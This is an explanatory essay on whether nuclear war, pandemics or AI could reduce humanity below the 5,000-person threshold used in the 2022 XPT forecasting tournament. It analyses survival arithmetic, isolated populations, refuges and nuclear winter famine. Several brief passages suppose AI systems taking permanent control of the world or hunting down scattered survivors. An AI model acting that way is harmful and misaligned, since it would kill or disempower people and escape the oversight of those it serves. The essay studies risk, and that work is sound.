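# Could a catastrophe reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people? Nuclear war, pandemics and AI

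## What the 5,000-person threshold means and how to test a scenario against it

Human extinction is the death of every human being. Since the invention of nuclear weapons, scientists and philosophers have asked what could cause it, and they most often discuss nuclear war, natural or engineered pandemics, and artificial intelligence that escapes human control. No event in recorded history comes close to the required scale, so researchers cannot estimate the probability from past cases. They rely instead on models of the physical effects and on the judgement of forecasters. Forecasters need an outcome that someone could in principle check, so the organisers of a 2022 forecasting tournament counted humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remained alive.

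### The tournament and its wording

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June through October 2022. It brought together experts on nuclear weapons, biological risk, AI and related subjects, and superforecasters, people with a tested record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions. Bridget Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. As Williams notes, the institute recruited some of the experts through organisations that work on existential risk, so they were not a cross-section of their fields.

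Participants first gave forecasts on their own, with written reasons, then argued in teams and revised their figures. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster whose account appears in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, thought that 59 questions spread the discussion too thinly. The organisers gave prizes for good arguments, but rewarding accuracy was harder, because forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to reward the winners, and a correct forecast of extinction could never be rewarded. For dates beyond 2030 they therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which each forecaster also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and those who came closest scored highest. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed its forecasts much over the four months.

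The tournament's two main outcomes were catastrophe and extinction. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity (830 million people at today's population) within five years. For extinction, forecasters gave the probability that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by 2030, 2050 and 2100, as quoted in Rose Hadshar's account of the AI results. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* gives the nuclear question, which has the same phrase with "one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons" as the cause. The organisers kept the matching questions about pathogens out of the main tournament because they feared that written arguments would spread dangerous ideas. Participants instead answered the pathogen questions in surveys before and after the tournament, without giving reasons, and only 7 of the 14 biorisk experts completed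 the later survey.

The tournament counted a population below 5,000 as extinction, so three thousand people living on a few islands would qualify. As Astral Codex Ten points out, literal extinction wasn't required. The deaths in a catastrophe must occur within five years, but the extinction questions have only an end date. A slow decline therefore counts as extinction as long as it takes the population below 5,000 before the end of 2100.

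### How many people have to die

The United Nations projects a world population of about 8.3 billion in 2026. It would fall below 5,000 only if 99.99994% of people died. If about one person in 1.7 million survived, that would be enough to keep the population from falling below the threshold.

| Share of humanity dead | Survivors | Survivors as a multiple of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.15 billion | 830,000 |
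| 90% | 830 million | 166,000 |
| 99% | 83 million | 16,600 |
| 99.9% | 8.3 million | 1,660 |
| 99.99% | 830,000 | 166 |
| 99.9999% | 8,300 | 1.7 |
| 99.99994% | about 5,000 | 1 |

Percentages make it hard to see how far a disaster is from reducing humanity to 5,000 people. A disaster that kills 99% of people still leaves roughly the population of Germany. It halves the population between six and seven times, whereas getting down to 5,000 takes almost 21 halvings. Measured in halvings, the 99% disaster goes about a third of the way.

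The table also shows that civilisation could end without everyone dying. Governments, power grids, world trade and modern medicine could all disappear in a disaster that kills 90% or 99% of people, or conceivably far fewer. But by most estimates the world before farming held only a few million people, who had none of these things, and everyone now alive is descended from them. Those people knew how to live as foragers, which most survivors of a modern collapse would not. Even so, an argument that civilisation would collapse has to be followed by a separate argument that fewer than 5,000 people would survive.

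### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Suppose an engineered virus kills 30% of humanity in two years. About 2.5 billion people would die, which is a global catastrophe by the tournament's definition, but 5.8 billion would survive. The definition excludes disasters that take more than five years to kill enough people. According to Astral Codex Ten, probably nothing in recorded history qualifies, since the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed perhaps 20% of the world's people but took decades. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of the field, cites one proposal that would count 10 million deaths, or 10 trillion dollars of damage, as a global catastrophe. The tournament's threshold is 83 times as many deaths.

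In the island case above, 3,000 people survive and everyone else dies, so humanity falls below 5,000 without going extinct. Whether the survivors would last is a separate question that depends partly on the minimum viable population, the smallest population with a good chance of lasting a stated length of time. If they did last and grew by 1% a year, the population would return to 8.3 billion after about 1,500 years. At 0.1% a year, it would take about 15,000 years.

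Literal extinction would require the last of those islanders to die too. It could happen without a global catastrophe. If something made everyone sterile, the population could fall to zero over a century without that cause killing 10% of humanity in any five-year period.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, a definition that has no population threshold. Literal extinction always meets this definition as people ordinarily understand it, but an existential catastrophe doesn't require extinction. If AI systems took permanent control of the world and kept eight billion people alive and comfortable with no say in anything that mattered, that would plausibly be an existential catastrophe even though nobody had died. If the descendants of the 3,000 islanders rebuilt, the event that reduced humanity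 to that number would still count as an XPT "extinction" but not as an existential catastrophe.

Forecasts of these outcomes measure different things but are often compared directly. Astral Codex Ten describes both Ord's estimate and the superforecasters' as the chance of extinction by 2100, and finds Ord's sixteen times higher. But Ord was estimating the chance of any kind of existential catastrophe by 2120, and Hadshar warns that Ord's figures are therefore not directly comparable with the tournament's. Some of the gap is real disagreement about the danger, but it is impossible to tell how much from the two numbers alone.

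The problem is worse for biological risk. Williams lists six forecasts, which cover five different outcomes: existential catastrophe, human extinction, a population below 5,000, a decline of more than 95%, and "infinite impact". The 95% line comes from the forecasting site Metaculus, which uses it in a series of questions on global catastrophes. A 95% decline would leave 415 million people, 83,000 times the XPT threshold, so a forecaster could consistently think such a decline fairly likely and a fall below 5,000 almost impossible. Another question on the site, *CTs AI Extinction Before 2100* (lbiii, 2024), uses the limit of 5,000 instead. Even the XPT's own participants answered under two definitions. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked them about "human extinction" given advanced AI, and Hadshar notes that it gave no further details of what that meant.

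The difference between killing nearly everyone and killing everyone also matters morally. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors could rebuild and their descendants might live for as long as the Earth stays habitable, perhaps a billion years. He expected most readers to disagree. Someone who gives no weight to the people whom extinction would prevent from being born will reject Parfit's conclusion and see mainly the extra deaths, which come to 83 million at today's population. On Parfit's view, the importance of a fall below 5,000 depends on whether the survivors recover.

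### Five questions for any scenario

One can test whether a disaster could reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by tracking the number of people alive from the first day to the end of the period being studied.

1. *How many die at first?* This covers the direct effects and the hunger, disease and disorder of the first few years. The answer should be a number of survivors, since "99% dead" and "99.99% dead" feel alike and differ by 82 million people.

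2. *Who is out of reach?* Some people live where the cause of death never arrives, or arrives too weakly to kill them.

3. *What happens to the survivors later?* They may recover, or dwindle over decades through hunger, disease, violence or too few births. Several groups may also fail together if they depend on the same thing, such as a supply of seed or fuel.

4. *Does anything pursue them?* Fallout and cold have no aim, and a virus spreads only where its hosts carry it. A human group or an AI system could search for the people it had missed and try again. Astral Codex Ten suggests that this may be why the tournament's participants rated AI the likeliest cause of extinction.

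5. *How likely is the whole chain?* Each step has its own probability, and a scenario reaches the threshold only if all the necessary steps occur.

A small formula shows why the people out of reach need a question to themselves. Let *N* be the world population, *r* the share of people whom the cause reaches, and *k* the share of those reached who die. Then

survivors = *N* × (1 − *r* × *k*).

A cause that reaches 99.99% of humanity (*r*) and kills 99.99% of the people it reaches (*k*) would leave about 1.66 million alive, half of whom it never reached. Even if it killed everyone it reached, the 830,000 people it missed would still be alive. To bring the population below 5,000, the people missed and the people who live through it must together number fewer than 5,000. More warheads or a deadlier virus mostly raise *k*, and past a certain point that makes almost no difference unless *r* rises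 as well. Imagining a disaster that kills 99% of people as somewhat worse is therefore not enough to get to 99.99994%, because the last survivors are disproportionately the people who are hardest for that particular cause to reach.

The formula gives a count for one moment, and stopping there is a common mistake. People who live through the first year of a disaster may be eating stored food that will run out in the second. An estimate of 50 million survivors after twelve months could be followed by 5 million after five years, or by a slow recovery. Relying on the first-year count can therefore make people too confident that humanity will go extinct if the count is low, or that someone will be alive in 2100 if it is high. Forecasters sometimes separate these stages. A Metaculus question listed beside lbiii's starts from a world population that has already fallen below 400 million, and is about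 whether extinction follows within 20 years.

The probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a certain kind of war has a 10% chance of happening this century, that such a war has a 1% chance of leaving fewer than a million people alive after its first years, and that a group of survivors that small has a 10% chance of later falling below 5,000. The product is 0.01%, or one in 10,000. A war bad enough to leave under a million people would probably have ruined much of the farmland and infrastructure they would need, so they would be more likely to dwindle than a million healthy people on an undamaged planet. The steps depend on one another even more when a single agent is behind all of them, since an AI system able to kill the first 99% might well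 be able to find many of the rest. Treating the steps as independent in such a case gives a probability that is too low, possibly far too low.

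## Who would be hardest to reach: remote peoples, islands, ships and bunkers

Most disasters would miss some people, and humanity stays above the threshold if at least 5,000 of them survive. Several XPT teams relied on this when they argued that an AI would struggle to kill nearly everyone. In the team write-ups that Hadshar quotes, one team put the population of the Sahara at two million and the number of uncontacted people (members of indigenous groups that avoid sustained contact with outsiders) at about ten thousand. Another team wrote that a single fully isolated tribe would be enough for humanity to survive the most extreme bioweapon. One tribe would prevent extinction, but the tournament's threshold was 5,000 people, and the largest uncontacted group on record has about 750 members.

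A forecaster needs to know how many people such groups contain, what protects them, how long they can live without deliveries, and whether they could have children. Children matter because the forecasts run to 2100, when a crew of 25-year-old men who survived a disaster in 2026 would be 99.

### Uncontacted peoples

Nobody has counted uncontacted people individually, so the best figures are for groups. *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025), by Survival International, a charity that campaigns for indigenous rights, lists at least 196 groups in ten countries. Brazil has 124 of them, and more than 95% of the groups live in the Amazon. The rest live in the dry Chaco forest of South America, on India's Andaman and Nicobar Islands, in Indonesia and in West Papua.

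The charity has an interest in a high number, but its method looks careful. It accepted a group that wasn't already widely known only if it had direct accounts from at least two sources or evidence that a government had verified. If anything the total is low, because Brazil counts each group separately while most other countries treat neighbouring groups of the same tribe as one people. Survival estimated 70 in 2000 and attributes the rise to better evidence. ICT, an indigenous news outlet, reported that a separate count by a working group on isolated peoples found 188 in South America alone, of which governments recognise only 60.

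The XPT team's ten thousand matches a figure in the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Indigenous peoples in voluntary isolation and initial contact in the Americas* (2013), which mentions calculations of some 200 peoples and approximately 10,000 persons. That covers only the Americas, and the commission warns that the true number is impossible to know. Across 196 groups, 10,000 people would average 51 per group, which is believable for groups that range from a handful to several hundred. *Brazil and Peru are failing uncontacted people*, a Guardian opinion piece by the indigenous leaders Cusurichi Palacios and Marubo, gives a much higher figure of tens of thousands of people in half of the groups. The groups in that half would have to average more than 200 people each. That is possible, but the largest groups that Survival describes have 500 and 750 people, so the figure looks too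 high.

Ten thousand is still the better guess for the number of uncontacted people in the Americas. Asia and the Pacific would add some more, including about 500 Hongana Manyawa on the Indonesian island of Halmahera.

Isolated peoples feed themselves, need no deliveries and raise children, so they are unusually well placed to survive if everyone else's supplies collapsed. Distance, forest and their own refusal to meet strangers also protect them. The Sentinelese, who live alone on a Manhattan-sized island in the Andamans, apparently came through the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami unharmed. When a coast guard helicopter came to check on them, one of them aimed an arrow at it.

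Uncontacted peoples are not completely isolated. Most groups have metal tools that they traded for with other tribes, took from nearby villages or found washed up on shore. The Hi-Merimã in Brazil appear to meet other uncontacted people regularly. An infection could spread through the same contacts. Even the Sentinelese have had visitors: two fishermen whose boat drifted ashore in 2006, a missionary in 2018 and a would-be social media influencer in 2025. According to Survival International, disease typically kills more than 80% of a newly contacted people in the Brazilian Amazon. Outsiders have some immunity to those diseases. Nobody would be immune to a new pathogen, so the difference in death rates between isolated peoples and everyone else should be smaller, but isolated peoples would still have no medical care.

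The groups may also be gone by 2100. Survival thinks almost half could disappear within ten years if present activity on their land continues. Logging directly threatens nearly 65% of the groups and mining more than 40%. A disaster that ended industrial logging and mining would remove those threats, but it might send hungry people from the towns into the forest.

### Islands, ice and desert

Remote islands have small populations that are much easier to count. Tristan da Cunha, in the South Atlantic, has roughly 240 people and no airstrip, and is about 2,800 km from Cape Town. Pitcairn has around 45 people, St Helena 4,400, the Falklands 3,700 and Easter Island 8,000. Together the five have about 16,000 people, more than three times the 5,000 threshold, and families live on all of them. They differ in how long they could last alone. Tristan's islanders fish, grow potatoes and keep livestock,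 so they could probably feed themselves in a normal climate, while Easter Island imports much of its food.

Turchin and Green write in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* that a good refuge island should be thousands of kilometres from large settlements, have fertile ground and fresh water, and rise high enough to escape a tsunami. They think a population of 100 to 1,000 would work best, because a larger one is harder to govern and to quarantine. It would take at least five such islands, each with 1,000 people, to keep humanity from falling below 5,000.

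Islands near Antarctica might receive less fallout because the winds around the pole partly separate their air from the rest of the atmosphere. Others could turn ships away during an epidemic, as some did in 1918. But Turchin and Green also describe ways that islands could fail as refuges. Migratory birds can carry influenza, ships can bring infected refugees, and high-latitude islands could ice over if the world cooled by a few degrees. An airstrip lets disease arrive faster. In 1961, a volcanic eruption forced everyone on Tristan da Cunha to leave for Britain. They could return only because Britain was able to take them in and ship them back, which might not be possible after a global catastrophe.

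The Arctic has far more people, about four million, but most of them live in towns that depend on the south for fuel and food. Many of the roughly 180,000 Inuit still hunt and fish, which would help, and they know how to live in severe cold. Turchin and Green worry that northern peoples who come to rely on rifles and motor boats will lose the older skills. Without ammunition or petrol, a hunter might still manage, but a village probably couldn't support its present population.

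The XPT team's estimate of two million people in the Sahara is too low, since Algeria's 2008 census counted about 2.5 million in just the eight provinces that cover most of the Algerian Sahara. But fewer than two million could live without the outside world, because most Saharans live in towns that depend on pumped groundwater and food from elsewhere. These towns also have roads and airports through which infection can arrive. The team's conclusion may still hold. If one in 500 of those 2.5 million Algerians could live from herds and oasis gardens, they alone would number 5,000.

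About 1,000 people spend the winter at Antarctic research stations. The stations are far from any likely target, and almost nobody arrives for months at a time, so an epidemic elsewhere would be unlikely to reach them then. They usually hold enough food for the winter and a reserve, which might last a year or so with rationing, but they can grow only a little fresh food. Crews include men and women but hardly any children. If no ship came the next summer, they would have to leave or starve.

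### Crews at sea

A nuclear-powered submarine makes its own oxygen and fresh water, so its food supply limits how long it can stay under water. Turchin and Green, in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, count 130 to 150 such submarines in the world's navies and guess that 35 to 70 are at sea at any moment. The real figures are secret. At 100 to 155 people a boat, that would be about 3,500 to 11,000 people, but a table in the same paper assumes only ten boats and about 1,000 people. The number of people on submarines on the day of the disaster might therefore be above 5,000 or well below it.

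Those crews could stay down for three to six months, but few of them could help to repopulate because they are overwhelmingly male. The US Navy opened submarines to women in 2010 and by 2016 had selected 50 for its Ohio-class ballistic missile submarines. In 2024 it commissioned its first attack submarine built for a mixed crew. The number of women has grown since 2016, but they remain a small minority. In a nuclear war, submarines would also be fighting, and each side would try to sink the other's.

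Merchant ships carry many more people. In 2020 the International Maritime Organization estimated that almost one million people were working on large cargo ships on any given day. According to an industry count a year later, women made up little more than 1% of seafarers. A cargo ship may have food for several weeks or a few months, after which the crew must find a port that still has some.

Crews at sea should not be counted as survivors of the whole catastrophe. A submarine that surfaces after four months has avoided the blast and the most intense fallout, but its crew then faces the second season of a nuclear winter, or a pandemic that may still be spreading, and needs food like everyone else on that coast. Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, gives the example of the Franklin expedition, more than 100 fit and well-supplied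 explorers whose ships became stranded in the Arctic. They slowly died because they didn't know how to hunt as the local Inuit did.

### Shelters and bunkers

Switzerland has gone further than any other country in building shelters for ordinary people, with about nine million places in roughly 370,000 shelters, enough for its whole population. If no one survived elsewhere, one Swiss resident in 1,800 would have to survive to keep humanity above the 5,000 threshold. The survivors would include families, farmers and doctors.

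The Swiss shelters should be much more useful against fallout and distant blasts than against a nearby explosion. *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead, 2015) repeats a newspaper report that Swiss law requires shelters able to withstand a 12-megaton explosion at 700 metres. That can't be right. A shelter that close would be inside the fireball, since a 15-megaton American test in 1954 made one about 7 km across. The same newspaper report says the shelters have 4.5 months of food and basic fuel, which is long enough for radiation to fall a great deal but too short to outlast years of failed harvests.

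By Beckstead's count, at least nine countries also have government bunkers for their leaders, though the bunkers' capacity is mostly secret. He doubts that officials would have time to get inside after a missile warning, and notes that the builders of Mount Weather, one of the American sites, first planned it for men only.

Among private companies, Radius Engineering estimated around 2010 that 10,000 people on three continents had access to its shelters, which it said could support them for between six months and five years. In 2012, Vivos had plans for 6,000 places, with a year of food. These figures come from the sellers and count places or customers. Nearly all of those people will be at home or at work when a disaster starts and, unlike a submarine's crew, will still have to travel to their shelter.

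Thick walls can protect people from a blast, but keeping out an infection requires filtered air at slightly higher pressure than the air outside, so that any leak blows outwards. Everyone who enters must also be free of the disease, which is harder to ensure. Turchin and Green raise the possibility of a slow bioweapon that, like HIV, spreads long before anyone falls ill. People could catch it before they had any reason to take shelter, then infect others inside.

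### Which dangers each group could withstand

The ratings below are rough judgements for a typical member of each group. "Search" means someone is trying to find and kill the survivors.

| Group | People (or places) | Time without supplies | Blast and fallout | Years of cold | Infection | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontacted peoples | 10,000 or somewhat more | Indefinite | Protected | Doubtful | Protected until contact | Partly protected |
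| Five remote islands | 16,000 | Months to indefinite | Protected | Partly protected | Protected if they turn ships away | Exposed |
| Inuit | 180,000 | Months for most | Mostly protected | Partly protected | Weakly protected | Exposed |
| Algerian Sahara | 2.5 million (2008) | Weeks in towns, indefinite for some herders | Mostly protected | Doubtful | Weakly protected | Exposed, except some nomads |
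| Antarctic stations in winter | 1,000 | About a year | Protected | Exposed once food runs out | Protected until summer | Exposed |
| Submarines at sea | 1,000 to 11,000 | 3 to 6 months | Protected unless attacked | Exposed after landing | Protected until landing | Protected for months |
| Cargo ships | Almost 1 million | Weeks to months | Mostly protected | Exposed after landing | Protected until landing | Exposed |
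| Swiss shelters | 9 million places | Up to 4.5 months | Protected except near a blast | Exposed once food runs out | Only with clean air and uninfected entrants | Exposed |
| Private bunkers | 16,000 places | 6 months to 5 years, by sellers' claims | Mostly protected | Protected while food lasts | Only with clean air and uninfected entrants | Protected only if secret |

No group in the table is well protected against all four dangers. Fallout is the easiest to escape because distance is enough, and distance also helps against infection. Years of cold are much worse for people who live on stored food, since a six-month supply is of little use when the next good harvest is several years away. People who can catch or grow food in the cold have the best chance, but their survival depends on how cold it gets and where. Islands can't be hidden from a search, and smoke from wood fires can reveal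 a village. At present, these groups are safe from search mostly because nobody is looking for them. Whether an AI system could find them all is a separate question.

### Adding the groups together

The table's total of more than 12 million overstates how many people humanity has in reserve. Nine million of those are shelter places in one small country, most of them empty today. Antarctic stations, cargo ships, Arctic villages and small islands lie thousands of kilometres apart, but most run on diesel and spare parts that ships bring from a few industrial countries. If refineries and ports stopped for good, these groups would all begin to fail within the same year or two, so they should not be counted as independent reserves.

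Rodriguez makes the opposing point that a catastrophe would leave survivors in scattered groups, and that a drought or outbreak that kills one group will usually spare the others. Many separate failures would have to happen at about the same time to kill everyone. She accepts that the argument weakens to the extent that the groups' fates are linked. How much this matters depends on whether the question is about extinction or about falling below 5,000 people.

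If we consider only the uncontacted peoples and assume for simplicity that each of the 196 groups has 51 members, at least 99 groups must survive to keep 5,000 people alive. If each group has a 60% chance of survival and their fates are independent, the probability that at least 99 survive is over 99%. If each group's chance is 40%, that probability drops below 1%, although it remains practically certain that some groups survive. But if a single Amazon-wide drought would either kill every group or spare them all, and the chance that they are spared is 40%, there is a 40% chance that more than 5,000 people live and a 60% chance that none do. Compared with independent fates at the same 40%, a shared fate makes this population far more likely to die out, but also more likely to stay above 5,000. Real groups would fall somewhere between these cases, and full independence is unlikely because more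 than 95% of them live in one river basin.

### Would purpose-built refuges add much?

Some researchers want to build refuges to improve the odds of survival. Beckstead discusses the views of three of them. Robin Hanson proposed a refuge for as few as 100 people, stocked with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers and their tools, because so few survivors couldn't run an industrial economy. Jason Matheny thought refuges on Earth might be more cost-effective than refuges in space, and Karim Jebari argued for underground refuges with people living in them at all times. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, make isolation and self-sufficiency the main requirements. Their preferred design is independent of the Earth's surface, so it would have to make its own food, perhaps by chemical synthesis, and get rid of its own waste heat.

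Beckstead doubts that any of this would change much. A refuge helps only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then do something for recovery that people outside can't. He finds that in most of the proposed disasters, one of the last two conditions wouldn't be met. A hostile AI would probably have little trouble destroying a bunker. After an earthquake, so many people would be alive outside that a refuge wouldn't be needed. If the damage to the environment lasts for a very long time, the people in the refuge eventually have to come out into it.

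Beckstead finds only two disasters in which people in a refuge might be the sole survivors. One is an attack with cobalt bombs, which are meant to spread long-lived radioactive cobalt over the whole planet. No such bomb is publicly known to have been built, and it probably couldn't spread the material evenly enough. The other is a pandemic engineered to kill everyone, though he thinks infecting the most isolated peoples would take a special effort. In a food crisis or a social collapse, he argues, a refuge would hold a tiny part of the world's remaining food and skills. An armed group that seized a grain store could do just as well. He does see some value in having stores, tools and people with the right skills already organised in one place, since survivors scattered over a continent would have trouble finding one another.

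Turchin and Green reply that even a one percent increase in the chance of survival is worth considering, especially when nobody knows how large some of the dangers are. They also report Jebari's later remark that refuges could pass on culture and give scattered survivors a place to gather, even if many people survived elsewhere. *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* likewise concludes that refuges are very promising. The one percent argument depends on how much weight one gives to future generations, and it doesn't show that refuges are the best use of the money. Beckstead guesses that biosecurity, nuclear security and ways to expand food production quickly would do more, though he doesn't work this out in detail.

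His case rests partly on people who are already isolated. He counted more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples and thought it would be very hard for one catastrophe to kill them all. If Survival is even roughly right that almost half of today's groups could be gone in ten years, that protection is weakening, and built refuges would add more than he allowed. Keeping loggers and miners off those groups' land would be cheaper than building refuges, and the groups have a right to that land in any case.

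Refuges are too small to have much effect on whether the population stays above 5,000, though Hanson's 100 people could prevent outright extinction. Even the fleet of ten purpose-built submarines that Turchin and Green price at around $100 billion would carry only 2,000 to 5,000 people. Their cheapest proposal is to put more women, seeds, tools and farming manuals aboard submarines that navies already operate, at a cost of $1 million to $100 million. This would add hardly anyone to the number alive after the first few months, but some of those crews could then have children and grow food.

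## Nuclear war and nuclear winter: who would still be alive and fed

A nuclear war would kill people by blast and fire within hours, by radioactive fallout within weeks, and by famine over several years. Soot from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere and cause nuclear winter, years of cold and dim sunlight that would lead to the famine. Nearly all islanders, desert herders and forest peoples would survive the first month, but high-altitude winds would then carry the soot around the planet.

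### Present arsenals and the first day

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) puts the world total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Armed forces could use about 9,745 of them. About 4,012 are deployed with missiles and aircraft, and 2,100 to 2,200 of those are on high alert. Russia and the United States own about 83% of the usable warheads. The usable total rose by roughly 130 in a year, according to Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026), and the last treaty limiting Russian and American long-range forces expired in February 2026. The world total is still far below its Cold War peak of more than 70,000.

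Researchers studying all-out nuclear war often use a scenario in which 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each hit cities in the United States, Russia, China, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. The explosions would kill about 360 million people, or 4.3% of today's population, and leave about 7.9 billion alive. The death toll would be less than half the XPT's threshold for a catastrophe, 830 million deaths.

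Blast can't do much more than this because warheads destroy a small area compared with the land people live on. A one-megaton warhead knocks down most houses over about 155 square kilometres. Blast area grows with the two-thirds power of explosive yield, so a 100-kiloton warhead does the same over about 33 square kilometres. If all 9,745 usable warheads had that yield and their circles didn't overlap, they would flatten about 325,000 square kilometres, which is slightly more than the area of Poland and 0.2% of the world's land. Warheads with three times the yield would still flatten less than 0.5%. Most of the dead would be in cities, but billions of people live outside them, and whole continents have few likely targets.

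### Fallout

Fallout depends on the height of the explosion. If the fireball touches the ground, it sucks up soil, and radioactive material sticks to the particles. The heavier particles fall within a day, mostly within a few hundred kilometres downwind. An explosion high up produces much finer particles, which can stay in the air for weeks or months and lose most of their radioactivity before they land. Military planners generally prefer ground bursts against missile silos and buried command posts, and airbursts against cities, because airbursts spread the blast further.

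The radiation is most intense at the start and fades quickly. If *R* is the dose rate one hour after the explosion, then the rate after *t* hours is roughly

dose rate = *R* × *t*^(−1.2).

Each time fallout becomes seven times older, it gives off about a tenth as much radiation. In a badly contaminated place, the rate might be 1,000 rads an hour one hour after the explosion, about 100 after seven hours, 10 after two days and 1 after two weeks. Someone who stood outside from the first hour would receive about 3,400 rads in those two weeks and would certainly die, since a dose of about 400 rads over a short period kills around half of the people who receive it. In a shelter that lets through one fortieth of the radiation, the old American standard for public shelters, the dose would be about 86 rads, which very few people die from. After two weeks people could work outdoors for an hour or two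 a day, but it would be unsafe to live there normally for much longer.

Most of the Southern Hemisphere would escape the worst of the fallout because nearly all likely targets are in the north, and air takes about a year to mix between the hemispheres. By then the radiation would be more than 50,000 times weaker than it was an hour after the explosions. But Australia hosts American military bases that Russia might attack, and people downwind of those would need shelter. Long-lived fallout would also cause cancers around the world, but these would appear decades later and wouldn't bring the population anywhere near 5,000.

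In 2020, Jeffrey Ladish, a researcher on catastrophic risks, examined whether existing weapons could kill everyone by fallout if someone tried, and concluded that they could not. He assumed 14,000 one-megaton ground bursts, each contaminating 8,000 square kilometres at more than 100 rads an hour, for a total of 112 million square kilometres. He compared this with 510 million square kilometres of land, but that is the area of the Earth's whole surface, including oceans. Land covers about 149 million, so the attack he assumed would contaminate three quarters of it. His conclusion still holds because his other assumptions greatly overstated the danger. The contaminated area grows roughly in proportion to yield, so 9,745 ground bursts of 100 kilotons would cover about 5% of the land. Fallout would also land in overlapping streaks, and many people under them would find shelter.

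Explosions in a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people and fallout about a tenth as many, according to Brian Toon's abstract for a lecture at Stanford, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026). Toon, an atmospheric scientist who helped develop the theory of nuclear winter in the 1980s, thinks environmental damage and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many people as the explosions, a number approaching the population of the planet.

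### How burning cities could cool the planet

Nuclear winter requires a chain of events, and if any of them didn't happen, the cooling would be prevented or much weaker. Warheads have to start fires in places with a lot to burn, and the fires have to produce large amounts of black soot. The rising hot air has to lift the soot above the weather, to around 12 kilometres or higher, before rain washes it out. Sunlight then heats the soot, which warms the air around it and rises further into the stratosphere, where it can stay for years because there is no rain. The ground receives less sunlight and cools, rainfall declines, and crops fail.

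Smoke from large wildfires has risen in this way. Fires in Canada in 2017 and in Australia in 2019 and 2020 put between 0.3 and 1 teragram (Tg, a million tonnes) of smoke into the stratosphere, and sunlight lifted it higher over the following weeks. But only 0.006 to 0.02 Tg of that smoke was soot. Scientists usually assume that an all-out war between the United States and Russia would produce 150 Tg of soot, at least 7,500 times as much. The fires are therefore evidence that sunlight can lift smoke, but they provide little evidence about how much soot a burning city would produce.

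Alan Robock of Rutgers University and his colleagues simulated the 150 Tg case with a modern climate model in 2007. Joshua Coupe, Robock and others repeated it in 2019 with a more detailed model. In the newer simulation, the soot cleared sooner but the planet cooled at least as much in the first few years, with summer temperatures below freezing across much of the Northern Hemisphere. At the worst point, the world's farmland gets about three quarters less sunlight and is almost 15°C colder on average. For comparison, the whole planet was about 5°C colder than now during the last Ice Age. The cold is worst one or two years after the war and lasts more than ten years.

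Cooling is much weaker near the equator and close to southern oceans, which hold their heat. In Robock's 2007 simulation, the equator cooled by about 5°C. A place there that now averages 26°C would still average about 21°C, so drought and dim light would threaten crops more than freezing.

### Who would still have food

In 2022 a team led by Lili Xia, also at Rutgers, estimated how soot from a nuclear war would affect the food supply. The researchers simulated the climate after six different amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 Tg. They put the results into a crop model covering maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat, and into a model of sea fish. They assumed that each country's other crops would do as badly as the average of those four, and that livestock numbers would fall with the supply of grass and feed.

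The results depend heavily on how people respond. Xia's team calculated how much food each country would have in the second year, assuming that all international food trade would stop, people would eat all stored food in the first year, and nobody would switch to hardier crops. In one version, farmers kept their animals as before. In another, they gave up livestock after the first year. The table uses an intermediate version, in which people eat half of the grain now fed to animals. It also assumes that each country gives 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many people as possible and nothing to everyone else. This is a way to count how many people could live, not a prediction of how anyone would share food.

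| Soot (Tg) | Warheads on cities | Yield of each (kilotons) | Killed directly | Without food at the end of the second year | Still fed, out of 6.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million | 6.4 billion |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million | 5.8 billion |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 4.6 billion |
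| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 4.2 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 1.4 billion |

The 5 to 47 Tg cases represent wars between India and Pakistan, although 500 warheads is more than experts believe the two countries own today. The population figure is for 2010 and leaves out some countries. The world has added roughly 1.3 billion people since then, but this wouldn't raise the number fed, because harvests limit how many people can eat. In the worst case, about 1.4 billion people would have food, which is roughly 16% of today's population and more than 270,000 times the 5,000 threshold.

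In that case China, Russia and the United States each lose about 99% of their food. India loses 65%, and the remaining third could feed more than 400 million people a 2010 diet if the farms still worked. Australia does best. Once it stops exporting, wheat supplies almost half of its calories, and in the model its spring wheat grows better or only slightly worse in the cooler weather. New Zealand also suffers less than most countries. Xia's team warned that refugees from Asia and elsewhere would probably arrive in both countries.

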